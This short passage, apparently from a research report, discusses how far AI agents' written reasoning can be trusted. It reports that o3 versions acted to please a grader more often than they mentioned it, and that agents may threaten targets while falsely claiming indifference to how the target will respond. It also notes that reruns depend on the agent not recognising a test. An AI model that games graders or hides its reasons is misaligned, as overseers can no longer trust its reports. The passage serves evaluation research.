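Models also leave reasons out of their transcripts. In the replayed attacks, only 11% to 57% of transcripts, depending on the model, contained any reasoning about real harm. In the tests by Højmark and colleagues, the early and late versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39–42%, so they apparently sometimes did so without mentioning it.

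A target should be especially careful with written reasoning that suggests an agent ignores the target's predicted response, because the agent can write that it would threaten anyone even if this is false, and its operator can instruct it to do so. Rerunning the agent relies less on its honesty, but still depends on the agent not recognising the test. If the agent stops making threats when the only change is that it expects refusal, its threats depended on the predicted response, even if it wrote that nothing would have stopped it.
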